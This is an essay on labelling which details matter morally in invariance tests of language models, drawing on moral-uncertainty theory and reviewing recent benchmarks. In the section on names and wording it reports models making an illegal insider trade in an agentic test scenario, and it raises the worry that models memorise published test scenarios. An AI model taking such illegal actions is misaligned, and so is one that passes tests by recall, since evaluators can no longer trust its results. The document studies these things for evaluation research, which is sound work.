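# Using moral uncertainty methods to label moral test items for AI

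## Invariance tests, relevance labels and moral uncertainty

An invariance test examines a language model's moral judgment when there is no agreed answer key. The tester gives the model a case, changes one detail, gives it the case again and checks whether the verdict stays the same. If the detail has no moral importance, the verdict should stay the same. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which details matter morally, and moral theories disagree about that. One proposal for settling such disagreements borrows from the philosophy of moral uncertainty, which studies how to decide without knowing which moral theory is correct. The test-maker would weight several theories by how likely each is to be correct, and use the weighted result to decide whether the detail matters morally.

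*ROSS, William David (1877-1971)* retells a case from the philosopher W. D. Ross in which Ted has promised to help Ed with the harvest, which would produce 1,000 units of good. Ted then finds that helping Belinda, to whom he has promised nothing, would produce 1,001 units. This is the base version. In the variant, Ted has made no promise to anyone, and helping Ed or Belinda would produce as much good as before. Suppose a model advises Ted to help Ed in the base version and Belinda in the variant. Should its verdict have changed?

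Ross was arguing against ideal utilitarianism, which the course page *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* defines as the view that an action is right if and only if it brings at least as much intrinsic value into the world as any other available action. By that standard, Ted should help Belinda in both versions, since 1,001 is more than 1,000. The promise makes no difference, so the model has made a mistake. Ross thought that common sense favors keeping the promise when breaking it would do only slightly more good. On that view, Ted should help Ed in the base version and may help Belinda in the variant, so the model got both right. Whether this pair of answers passes therefore depends on which theory the test-maker had in mind.

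Ted's two situations make up one *item*, which consists of a base version and a variant that differs in one *feature*. A feature is a detail that a writer can change while holding the rest fixed. The item's *relevance label* records whether the changed feature matters morally. Ted's promise is a *contested feature* because it matters on some of the theories under consideration and not on others.

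### Testing without an answer key

The method came to ethics from a more general problem. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked how people could find errors in a model whose answers they are in no position to grade. Their solution was to look at several related inputs together. Suppose the inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in some relation P, and suppose P guarantees that the true answers, whatever they are, stand in a relation Q. A model f is then consistent if

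P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

When a model violates this condition, at least one of its answers must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. In the simplest version, invariance, P holds when the inputs are equivalent and Q holds when the answers are close to each other.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, for example, plays far better than any human, so no human can reliably grade its evaluation of a position. But rotating a board that has no pawns and no castling rights cannot change who is winning, so the engine should evaluate both versions the same way. Fluri and colleagues ran this check on 200,000 artificial positions, which the engine scored from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In 0.6% of them, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. The approach also works where people disagree about the right answer, because some inconsistencies reveal a mistake even if we don't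 know who deserves bail, for instance. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects and then altered the criminal records. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

Invariance tests appeal to people who test moral judgment because they can count changed verdicts without having to define a right answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) write that correctness is undefined in normative judgment. They made small edits to everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, such as changing the location or the weather, and 7.5% of the models' verdicts changed. That rate is largely within the range by which the models disagreed with themselves on repeated runs.

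Passing an invariance test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, point out that a model producing the same generic text for every case would look perfectly invariant even if it detected nothing in them. For a similar reason, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) separately measures whether a verdict stays the same when the order of the options is reversed and whether it stays the same despite the user's own slant on the story.

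The larger difficulty is with the relation P. In chess, the rules guarantee that the rotated board has the same value, and anyone who knows the rules can confirm it. For Ted's item, we would need a guarantee that the right verdict is the same in any two cases that differ only in whether Ted made a promise. Ross and the ideal utilitarian disagree about whether this is true, and only moral theory can provide the guarantee.

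An invariance requirement has no content until someone says which features of a situation are morally relevant, though some recent work presents invariance testing as free or nearly free of moral commitments. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) require a model's verdicts to stay fixed while the morally relevant features stay fixed, and to respond when those features change. They argue that one can check this from behavior alone, without a moral standard. This is nearly right for rewording, since nobody thinks that a paraphrase alters what an agent should do. Rewording alone moved the rate at which models chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. But Libert and colleagues also vary the harm from a chemical spill and the price of an upgrade offered to an elderly customer, which relies on a judgment that harm and price matter. Hardly anyone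 would dispute that judgment, but many people would dispute one about Ted's promise.

The test-maker's position is also somewhat circular, because writing a relevance label takes the same ability that the test is supposed to measure. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists identifying morally relevant features as one of five dimensions of moral competence.

### Two ways for a label to be wrong

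Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries who fail to give a large part of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) notes that many people who hear this argument reject it. The book also estimates that saving a child's life through an effective charity costs about $3,200, and says that on the common-sense view it would clearly be wrong to let a child drown to keep that sum. This example needs little change to become a test item. In the base version, a passer-by can save a child drowning nearby at a cost of $3,200. The feature being tested is distance, so the variant places the child in a distant country and keeps the cost and the chance of success the same.

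If distance does matter but the label marks it as irrelevant, a model that treats the nearby rescue as a duty and the distant one as optional will fail the item, while a model that ignores distance will pass. If a developer then trains models to pass the test, the training will remove a justified distinction.

Now suppose that distance does not matter but the label marks it as relevant. The tester will probably drop the item from the invariance test, which then won't catch a model that gives too little weight to the distant child. Or the tester may keep the item and expect the verdict to change, so that a model that correctly treats the two children alike fails. This kind of error can be very bad, for example if the label wrongly marks the child's skin color as relevant.

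Even a few wrong labels can distort a score. Suppose a test has 200 items labeled "irrelevant", but in 15 of them the changed feature does alter the right verdict. A model that judged every case correctly would fail those 15 items, or 7.5%, while a model that never changed its verdict would fail none and rank first. These numbers are invented, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the same 7.5% flip rate for small edits, so mislabeling on this scale could be as large as the effect under study.

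Fluri and colleagues mostly use checks that hold without exception, accepting that they will find fewer errors so that they can be confident each one is real. A moral tester could likewise apply the label "irrelevant" only where every serious theory agrees, and leave out contested features. This is sensible for features like weather and font size, but it leaves untested how models handle promises, distance, and the difference between killing and letting die. A model could then draw any distinction along those lines without failing a test. The reason to weight theories is to test these contested features anyway.

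### Three moral theories

According to *consequentialism*, the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. The best-known form, utilitarianism, judges consequences by well-being; ideal utilitarians add other goods, such as good character and understanding. A feature matters to a consequentialist when it changes how good the outcomes are. Ted's promise could therefore matter if breaking it would disappoint Ed or if a broken promise is bad in itself. The stipulated totals of 1,000 and 1,001 rule this out only if they already include any such disappointment or badness.

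The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) places deontology among theories about which choices morality requires, forbids or permits, in opposition to consequentialism. Deontologists deny that producing good is the only thing that fundamentally matters, so they hold that a person may be permitted, or even required, to do something other than what would have the best outcome. Ross argues for this in *What Makes Right Actions Right*, using the example of an ordinary person who keeps a promise. A deontologist can decide a case by who promised what to whom, even when the outcomes are equally good.

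*Virtue ethics* starts from character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of an honest person, who treats the fact that a statement would be a lie as a strong, though perhaps not overriding, reason against making it. Virtue ethicists also rely on practical wisdom, which includes the capacity to see which features of a situation are morally important and, sometimes, that only one of them is. The theory is awkward for a label-writer because it describes the ability to notice relevant features but offers no general list of them.

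According to the same encyclopedia entry, each of the three approaches can make room for virtues, consequences and rules. A label-writer therefore cannot infer a theory's answer from the name of its school. For example, two consequentialists can disagree about Ted if only one of them thinks a broken promise is bad in itself.

### Uncertainty about the theories

MacAskill and colleagues define *moral uncertainty* as uncertainty that stems from moral or evaluative matters, not descriptive ones. In their example, Alice has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but she does not know whether she must donate it, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Similarly, the writer of Ted's item has stipulated all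 the facts but still does not know how to label it.

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a moral theory, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and a person's credences in all the rival theories sum to 1. Someone might have a credence of 0.6 in ideal utilitarianism and 0.4 in Ross's view. MacAskill and colleagues do not insist that people's credences are this precise, and they leave open whether the relevant credences are the ones a person has or the ones they ought to have. *Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to one theory. Some theories may only rank the options, while others also imply how much better one option is than another. In general, MacAskill and colleagues call an option permissible according to a theory when the theory makes no available option more choiceworthy.

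In their framework, a "theory" can be a complete moral system, a partly specified view, or a single moral consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. A test-maker could therefore assign a credence directly to the claim that a promise in itself gives Ted a reason, without first working out how likely utilitarianism is as a whole. For most items, the narrower question is more manageable.

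MacAskill and colleagues use the case of Jane to show why a person's moral credences should affect what she does. Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She leans toward the view that animal welfare has no moral value but thinks the opposite view plausible. Choosing the risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, so ordering the foie gras seems inappropriate even if the view she favors is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes an opposing position, externalism, on which beliefs about basic moral principles have no bearing on what one ought to do. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden have defended versions of it.

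The externalists' objection has some force against labels in particular. Jane has to order something, and a theory of moral uncertainty is meant to guide that choice. A relevance label looks more like a statement of fact, because the promise either matters or does not, whatever anyone's credences are. A test-maker can compute a *credence-weighted label* from several theories' answers and the credences in them, but this label cannot establish whether the promise matters. It is better understood as a decision about how to score a model while that remains unknown.

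No known published benchmark labels its items this way, so for now we have to use worked examples in place of results. There are three main candidate methods. Under *my favorite theory*, the decision-maker follows the moral theory they have the highest credence in. Under *maximizing expected choiceworthiness* (MEC), they average each option's choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by credence, and pick the option with the highest average. In a *moral parliament*, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do.

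## How current benchmarks decide which features are morally irrelevant

In five studies from 2025 and 2026, the researchers mostly decided for themselves which details were morally irrelevant, sometimes with help from a language model or from a few experts who checked a sample. None of the teams worked out what rival moral theories imply about each detail. Often they had no need to, since no serious theory makes the color of a hospital's walls morally relevant. But some of the changes that the researchers made or chose not to make matter under some theories and not others.

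### Moods and smells

Some psychology experiments suggest that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they hear a lawnmower. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) looks for a similar weakness in language models. It places one of 60 "moral distractors", 30 short texts and 30 images, before each moral question. A third of the distractors are pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. One of the unpleasant texts describes a drunk stranger grabbing your sleeve at a train station.

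The texts and images came from psychology databases, where people had already rated how pleasant each one was. Shaw and colleagues then filtered them by hand. They removed emotionally extreme stories, such as one about a death in the family, because such an event could plausibly excuse someone from their usual duties. They also removed stories with a moral lesson. They put the word "Later" between the text and the question so that the two would seem less connected.

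This filter already involves a moral judgment. On a common view, a grieving person may skip a duty they would otherwise have to fulfill. A strict consequentialist would deny that grief in itself excuses anything, although it may change what the person can do well. Shaw and colleagues did not have to settle this, because they left grief out. They acknowledge that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual" and that they cannot guarantee it for every use of their distractors.

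Shaw and colleagues' main test used MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 short scenarios with two options each. In about half of these, one option is clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. They measured how much probability a model gave to the option that follows a common moral rule. Their headline result, a shift of over 30%, comes from a single small model, Llama-3.2-3B. In the clear cases, its average probability for that option fell from 96.2% with no distractor to 66.5% after an unpleasant text. Neutral texts lowered it to 75.7%, so about two thirds of the drop came from having any story before the question. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 98.0% to 86.1% after unpleasant texts, while the much larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 99.8% to 98.8%. Images had little effect on the two models tested with them.

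No major moral theory permits abandoning a hit-and-run victim because of a bad mood. However, Shaw and colleagues asked the models which option they *would* choose, not which one they should choose, and a bad mood can affect what a person would do. When Qwen3-4B was allowed to reason before answering, its reasoning mentioned that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and it covered what someone in that state was likely to do. Part of the shift may therefore be a reasonable answer to a question about behavior.

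Two further tests avoid this problem because the models judged other people's actions, while the distractor happened to the judge. Whether someone else acted wrongly clearly does not depend on what the judge has just smelled. Across 500 everyday situations, the probability that Qwen3-4B gave to "It's wrong" rose from 11.9% to 33.1% after unpleasant texts, compared with 16.9% after neutral ones. This is better evidence of a real failure. GPT-4.1's judgments also shifted, but it condemned slightly more after neutral texts than after unpleasant ones.

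### Names and wording

Paraphrases seem even safer to treat as morally irrelevant than moods. Libert and colleagues wrote each of their three scenarios in five ways, keeping every number and, in their judgment, every morally relevant feature the same. They ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of stakes. For eight of the nine models, at least one scenario had two paraphrases whose rates differed by more than 50 percentage points at the same level of stakes. They describe no independent check of the paraphrases, but differences that large are hard to explain by an accidental change in meaning.

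They also tested smaller changes, which they call morally inert, on an existing scenario in which an AI agent can trade illegally on inside information. They varied the names of the AI, its manager, the company, the stock and the agent's tools, as well as the formatting and wording. They ran each variant 300 times. Llama 3.3 70B never made the illegal trade under some company names, and made it 88.7% of the time under others. Across all the changes, three other models had gaps of 49 to 71 points between their highest and lowest rates.

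As long as a company's name carries no information about the trade, it is irrelevant under every theory. Tool names need more care, because an agent learns from a tool's name what the tool does. A new name that makes a dangerous tool sound harmless changes what the agent can foresee, which matters to the moral assessment of an action under many theories. Libert and colleagues cite other research in which models took dangerous actions more often when their tools had more benign names. We should not count all of this difference in behavior as a failure of invariance.

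Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the illegal trade under any variant. Libert and colleagues cannot tell whether these models have a firm disposition against insider trading or learned in training to refuse this published scenario. They connect such doubts to a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew in *Nature* in 2026 between moral performance (producing acceptable answers) and moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). By Libert and colleagues' account, Haas and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

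Changing a morally relevant feature of the scenario might reveal whether a model's refusal to trade on inside information is a facsimile. Suppose the information had already appeared in the newspapers, so that the trade was legal. A model that understands what is wrong with insider trading should then be willing to trade, while one that merely recognizes the scenario might still refuse. Changing more names would not reveal this difference, because a model that had memorized the refusal would still refuse whatever the names were. So a test-maker needs to know which features matter as well as which do not.

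### Background details

van Nuenen and Sachdeva needed small edits to 2,939 Reddit dilemmas, too many to write by hand, so they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write them. For one type of edit, they told it to change exactly one morally irrelevant detail and suggested the weather, the time of day, colors and minor hobbies. They told it not to touch relationships, intentions, outcomes or anything else that could affect moral judgment. For the other two types, Gemini added an irrelevant sentence or removed a non-essential one. In effect, the researchers left most of the decisions about relevance to a language model.

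Two reviewers then audited 100 edited dilemmas of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. They agreed less about whether an edit had also changed something by accident. One reviewer flagged 19 of the 100 and the other flagged 8, and their overall rate of agreement implies that they had only one flagged edit in common. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva correctly point out that standard agreement statistics look poor when nearly all the answers are the same, but this does not tell us which of the 26 flagged edits had a real problem.

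A sentence that looks like background may be morally relevant. In a post about body image, Gemini deleted the narrator's opening statement that she was 21, 5'4" and 200 pounds, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. If the quarrel was about a remark on her body, her weight could affect how much the remark was likely to hurt, which matters to a consequentialist, and whether it was honest or cruel, which matters to a virtue ethicist. It is hard to call the sentence irrelevant without reading the rest of the post.

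A few edits like this would barely affect the low overall rate of changed verdicts, but they would matter much more to anyone who treats each changed verdict as a mistake.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues first gave six models 12 published moral vignettes. Four of the models identified the morally relevant features better than lay people did. But published vignettes usually leave out irrelevant details, which removes the hard part of the task. For a second experiment, they had GPT-4o rewrite 30 everyday stories to remove morally loaded words and hide the relevant features among irrelevant ones. An independent moral philosopher then picked the best 12. In one of these, Ethan, who is bisexual, inspects a home for a cat rescue on a warm day. He hears a train and sees three thin children in threadbare clothes. The children's condition is morally relevant, but the train and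 Ethan's sexuality are not.

On these cases, three of the six models did worse than lay people at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the weakest, with a score that implies raters would prefer its answer to the lay answer about 41% of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people.

Kilov and colleagues got these results without an answer key, by showing 586 members of the public pairs of answers and asking which one better identified the morally salient features. On average, 73% of raters chose the more popular answer in a pair, and 72% did so in the first experiment. These figures cover several questions about the quality of the answers, and they measure agreement about which answer was better, not about which features were relevant. The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because if eight people chose at random between two answers, the more popular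 one would still get about 64% of the votes on average.

The comparison with lay people was also demanding, because Kilov and colleagues selected the best of several lay answers for each case but used each model's first answer. "Worse than lay people" therefore means worse than a good lay answer. They also selected the best of the philosophers' answers, but the raters were lay people, who may have given a philosopher no credit for noticing something that most people overlook. So I would not conclude that philosophers are no better than lay people at writing relevance labels.

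### Why MORPH-1K gives a better result

A year later, Kilov and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases that GPT-5.4 wrote. They added three kinds of noise to each case: a text from Shaw and colleagues' collection, an unrelated chat between a user and an AI, or irrelevant details that GPT-5.4 wrote into the story. They kept an edit only if it lowered the share of morally charged words, according to a dictionary that scores words for their moral associations. They then had GPT-5.4 add features that might matter in other circumstances but not in the case at hand. Two experts read 30 of the edited cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

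Thirty cases is a small sample of 1,000. Even if the experts had found no problems in it, up to about 10% of the remaining cases could contain one, at the usual 95% confidence level. One of the paper's examples is doubtful. Anika wants to skip a family ritual for dividing up the care of elderly relatives and hire an agency instead, partly because the ritual pushes unpaid work onto the same women each year. The edited version adds a ticking clock, creaking chairs and the fact that Anika works as a nurse. The clock and chairs are harmless, but a consequentialist might think that a nurse would give better care than a stranger, and someone concerned with fairness might think that a woman who cares for patients all day has already done her share. A dictionary of moral words is a poor way to catch this, because the problem is how her job bears on this particular dispute.

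Kilov and colleagues did not ask for verdicts. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, with and without the noise, and used a separate model to score how similar the features were in meaning. If A and B are the two lists, the score is

sim(A → B) = (1/|A|) · Σ_{a ∈ A} max_{b ∈ B} cos(a, b).

They matched each feature in one list to the most similar feature in the other and averaged the similarity scores. They did this in both directions. For comparison, they calculated a floor for each model, the average similarity between its answers to unrelated cases.

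| Model | Floor | Average similarity with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.853 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.61 | 0.853 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.69 | 0.850 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.849 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.834 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.64 | 0.824 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.63 | 0.803 |

Every model scored well above its floor. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect a bad failure. It is much less able to detect a small one, such as treating one irrelevant detail as relevant, which is the mistake the benchmark is meant to find. Suppose a model lists ten features for Anika's case. Nine match the original list at 0.86, and the tenth, her job, matches nothing and scores 0.61. The average is still 0.835. When the original features are compared with the model's list instead, the score does not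 fall at all, because every original feature still has its match.

The noise did change how many features most of the models listed. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change in format, with models dividing the same content more or less finely, but they acknowledge that some of it could be a moral change that their measure is too coarse to detect.

Shaw and colleagues suspect that earlier studies were pessimistic partly because they relied on small or ad hoc sets of cases and on comparisons with people. Another difference is that *Discerning What Matters* compared models with good human answers, while MORPH-1K compares each model with itself. For three of the four model families, Shaw and colleagues tested only small models, with three or four billion parameters, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, was already fairly steady.

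The most important difference is probably between listing features and reaching a verdict. GPT-5.4 was tested in both MORPH-1K and Libert and colleagues' study. In MORPH-1K, its lists of features stayed similar under noise, but in the other study, paraphrasing moved its choices by up to 97 percentage points. The two studies used different cases and changes, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, a model can list the same features each time and weigh them differently, and MORPH-1K would not show that difference.

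### Point of view and partiality

When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed who was telling the story, 24.3% of verdicts changed, well above the 4–13% of cases in which models gave different verdicts on the same text. They used Gemini to rewrite each post either as a first-person dilemma without the forum's jargon or as a third-person story about "the main person". The third-person versions changed slightly more verdicts (27.3%) than the first-person versions (21.3%).

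Some of this may have nothing to do with point of view, because the models also received different instructions and answer labels for each format. For example, labels such as "Main_At_Fault" replaced the forum's own categories. Changes like these have large effects. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the dilemma the same but asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed.

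A change of grammatical person alone should not matter on any moral theory. If it was wrong for Ana to read her sister's diary, it was wrong whether Ana or a neighbor tells us. But a new narrator can change what we have reason to believe. People tend to describe their own behavior generously, so "I asked him calmly" is weaker evidence of calm than the same report from a neutral observer. Rewriting can also alter the facts slightly, as in one example where "my ex" became "their partner". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites can affect how responsible someone seems, how clear their intentions are and how close the people are to each other, all of which can be morally relevant.

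The theories really do disagree about closeness. Suppose a woman can save either one child or two others, and two versions of the case differ only in whether the one child is her daughter. An impartial utilitarian who holds the outcomes fixed will tell her to save the two in both versions. Many deontologists think she may save her daughter, or even that she must, so the relationship is decisive for them but irrelevant to the utilitarian. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva told Gemini not to change relationships when it changed the point of view. That was sensible for their purposes, but we can learn little from their results about how models handle partiality.

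### Where contested features appear

These studies do include contested features, but usually where nobody has to label them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made a separate group of edits that added sentences such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". A virtue ethicist may think a pattern of behavior reveals a lot about what the narrator did wrong, while a consequentialist judging only this act will care about the pattern only if it affects the likely results. These edits changed 10.8% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not treat the changes as failures, because a model might be responding sensibly to new information or merely being swayed by rhetoric. Based on the direction of the changes, they suggested that models judge the narrator's credibility, trusting self-criticism and distrusting self-defense.

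The 12 new vignettes in *Discerning What Matters* include more examples. Marcus, who is out of work and has a sick partner, receives a job offer to develop facial recognition that governments could use to track dissidents. If he declines, the job will go to another candidate, who has already proposed making the system more powerful. A consequentialist may consider this the most important fact in the story, while a deontologist may reply that what someone else would do is no excuse for taking part. In another vignette, Julian has just read a book about octopus intelligence when his grandmother proudly serves him octopus at her 80th birthday dinner. Whether the octopus's mind matters depends on a view about animals that many people reject.

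Kilov and colleagues could use these cases without deciding either question because they asked raters to compare whole answers. An invariance test requires such decisions. If a variant of Marcus's case removes the other candidate, the test-maker has to say in advance whether the verdict may change.

Asking experts would not be enough, because they may agree only because they share a moral theory. Two experts who label the other candidate irrelevant may both be deontologists, and two consequentialists might agree just as firmly on the opposite label. If two experts agree that a ticking clock is irrelevant, we can be confident that others would too, because no moral theory makes it relevant. Some benchmarks, such as ETHICS and MoReBench, draw on named moral theories, but none of these five studies used theories to decide which features were irrelevant. For Marcus's case, it would help to know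 which theories the experts relied on and how confident they were in them.

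## What it means for a feature to matter on a moral theory

An agent on the way to an appointment with a friend meets a stranger who needs help. The agent has time to keep the appointment or help the stranger, but not both. In the base version the agent promised the friend to come, and in the variant the agent made no promise. Even someone who is sure that deontology is correct could interpret the question of whether the promise matters in two ways, as being about whether it changes what the agent should do or about whether it counts for anything at all. The two answers can differ, so a test-maker has to choose one interpretation before weighting anyone's answers.

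### Which properties matter, and how much

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, describe a moral theory as having two components. One lists the properties that matter in each situation, and the other ranks sets of those properties. Together, the components determine which options are permissible and explain why.

In this framework, a property belongs to an option in a context, which is the situation in which someone has to choose. Suppose the options are meals and the contexts are menus. Being vegetarian is an *option property*, because a vegetarian meal is vegetarian on any menu. Offering at least two meals is a *context property*, because it depends only on the menu. Having the most calories is a *relational property*, because the same meal can have the most calories on one menu but not on another.

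The promise to the friend is a context property, a fact about the agent's situation that holds whatever the agent does. Breaking a promise is a relational property. Helping the stranger has this property in the base version but not in the variant. Relational properties like this one allow a fact about the past to bear on one option and not the other.

Write N(x, C) for the set of relevant properties that option x has in context C, and S ⊵ T when the set S weighs at least as much as the set T. The permissible options in C are then

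R(C) = {x available in C : N(x, C) ⊵ N(y, C) for every available y}.

For a utilitarian, the only relevant properties are amounts of total welfare, and larger amounts rank above smaller ones. Dietrich and List work through a case from Bernard Williams, in which a captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine of them if Jim, a passer-by, kills one. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim should accept. Their deontological theory also counts deaths, but it adds a second property, that the person choosing does the killing. It ranks any set of properties that includes this one below any set that doesn't, so Jim must refuse.

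### Scores for the appointment

The table gives choiceworthiness scores for keeping the appointment (K) and helping the stranger (H) under three theories. The numbers are invented for illustration. They are for comparing options within a row, and nothing yet justifies comparing a 10 in one row with a 6 in another.

| Theory | K, promise | H, promise | K, no promise | H, no promise | Does the verdict change? |
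|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | No: help in both |
| Deontology | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes: keep, then help |
| Virtue ethics | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Yes: keep, then help |

Adding up weights is one way to get the deontological scores, and Dietrich and List treat it as a special case of ranking sets. Keeping a promise adds 10, helping someone in need adds 2 and breaking a promise subtracts 2. With the promise, keeping the appointment scores 10 and helping scores 2 − 2 = 0. Without the promise, keeping the appointment scores 0 and helping scores 2.

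The consequentialist row depends on a stipulation, as in Ted's case, that each option has the same consequences in both versions. In ordinary life, a friend who was promised something may turn down other plans and wait longer, and the promise matters to a consequentialist because of such effects.

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz draws the same distinction using the example of an umbrella. Rain is a good reason to carry one, but most people care about staying warm and dry, not about rain for its own sake. Rain matters to them because it affects whether the umbrella will help. Schwarz therefore separates the things that ultimately matter to someone from the facts that show which option will promote them. For the consequentialist in the table, a promise is one of those facts and doesn't ultimately matter.

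A test-maker who wants this row to hold has to write the stipulation into the story. For example, the story could say that an acquaintance assured the friend that the agent would come, so that the friend waits just as long and feels just as let down with or without a promise. The acquaintance should appear in both versions, so that the promise is the only difference. Even then, a model might assume that breaking a promise damages trust in a way that merely failing to turn up does not. If it changed its verdict for that reason, it would be reasoning as a good consequentialist would, but its answer would be scored as a failure under the label "irrelevant".

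Dietrich and List define consequentialism as the view that only option properties matter, provided that the description of an option includes all of its consequences. If a consequentialist values the same things in every context, a promise with no effect on the consequences cannot matter. But some philosophers, such as Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore, use the word more broadly. They count theories as consequentialist even if they give special importance to what the agent personally does, and such a theory could treat the agent's own broken promise as a bad result in itself. Dietrich and List worry that if we keep admitting properties in this way, every theory will count as consequentialist. For labeling, it is enough to record which version of consequentialism gave the answer.

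### Changing the verdict and counting as a reason

Let B be the base version and V the variant, with the same options available in both. The changed feature is *verdict-relevant* on a theory if the theory permits different options in the two versions (R(B) ≠ R(V)). It is *reason-relevant* if the change gives at least one option x a relevant property or takes one away (N(x, B) ≠ N(x, V)).

Every verdict-relevant feature is also reason-relevant, assuming that the theory ranks sets of properties the same way in every context. If no option gained or lost a relevant property, the theory would be ranking the same sets in both versions, so it would permit the same options. Dietrich and List also consider theories whose ranking varies with the context, such as one on which parents should give their own child's welfare twice the weight of another child's. They show that, with some exceptions, we can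 redescribe these theories with a fixed ranking by adding the feature that shifts the weights (here, who the parent is) to the relevant properties.

A feature can be reason-relevant without being verdict-relevant. Suppose the stranger is having a heart attack, and the deontologist gives helping a weight of 20 instead of 2. With the promise, keeping the appointment scores 10 and helping scores 20 − 2 = 18. Without the promise, the scores are 0 and 20. The agent should help in both versions, so the promise is not verdict-relevant. It is still reason-relevant and could have other effects, such as the agent owing the friend an apology.

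Labels should ignore properties that are reason-relevant only in a trivial sense. A theory could list a property that all the available options share, such as being open to an agent who wears a coat, without this ever affecting a choice. Dietrich and List call a property *redundant* if all of the options' relevant sets contain it or none do, since deleting it changes no verdict. If labels counted redundant properties, a label-writer could mark the coat as reason-relevant.

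An invariance test scores verdicts, so its labels should record verdict-relevance. In the heart-attack item, a model that answers "help" both times matches the deontologist's verdicts, and a label of "relevant" based on the deontologist's reasons would wrongly fail it. A test like MORPH-1K, in which Kilov and colleagues asked models to list the morally relevant features of a case, needs labels for reason-relevance instead, because a model that left out the promise would have missed part of the deontologist's reasons.

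### Same verdicts, different reasons

We can't always tell what matters on a theory from its verdicts alone. The heart-attack item shows that changing one feature and comparing the verdicts can miss a reason. Dietrich and List go further, arguing that two theories can agree about every possible case and still disagree about what matters. They cite Derek Parfit, who argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism largely coincide in their recommendations. We can accept that such agreement is possible without accepting Parfit's example.

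Suppose Ruth and Omar are both deontologists who accept the scores in the table. Ruth uses the weights above, on which the stranger's need always counts for 2 and breaking a promise counts for −2. Omar thinks the stranger's need does not count at all once the agent has made a promise. He scores helping 0 in the base version because he sees no relevant reason for or against it. Now consider a different item, in which the agent has made the promise in both versions but the stranger needs help in only one. Without the need, Ruth's score for helping falls from 0 to −2, while Omar's stays at 0. Both say "keep the appointment" throughout. The stranger's need is reason-relevant for Ruth but not for Omar, though we could not tell this from their verdicts on these cases.

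A case with a large enough need would separate their views, because Ruth would break the promise and Omar would not. But theories can also differ while giving the same verdict in every case. Dietrich and List would call Omar's view relativist, because different properties matter in different contexts. They prove that every relativist theory in their framework has a counterpart that gives the same verdicts but on which the same properties matter in every context. On the counterpart to Omar's view, the property that always matters could be "meets a need when no promise stands in the way". Verdicts alone therefore can't show whether the need itself matters in some contexts or this more complicated property matters in all of them.

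Philosophers disagree about how much it matters which explanation is right when two moral theories give the same verdicts. Dreier thinks it matters little, while Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares about moral reasons should care. They compare such theories to scientific theories that predict the same observations but disagree about what causes them. A test-maker can label verdict-relevance without taking a side, because theories with the same verdicts get the same labels. To label reason-relevance, someone has to ask the theory's defenders what they think matters.

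Dietrich and List's framework does not settle which features matter on a moral theory. Schwarz points out that if coffee comes in red cups and tea in blue ones, we could predict a coffee drinker's choices perfectly by treating the color of the cup as the only property that matters. He objects that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property matter. They do acknowledge a related problem. If any property is allowed, even "being this option in this context", their framework can represent every possible set of verdicts and explains nothing. So someone has to decide in advance which properties are sensible candidates, which is a much more serious assumption for a feature as vague as "closeness" than for promises or need.

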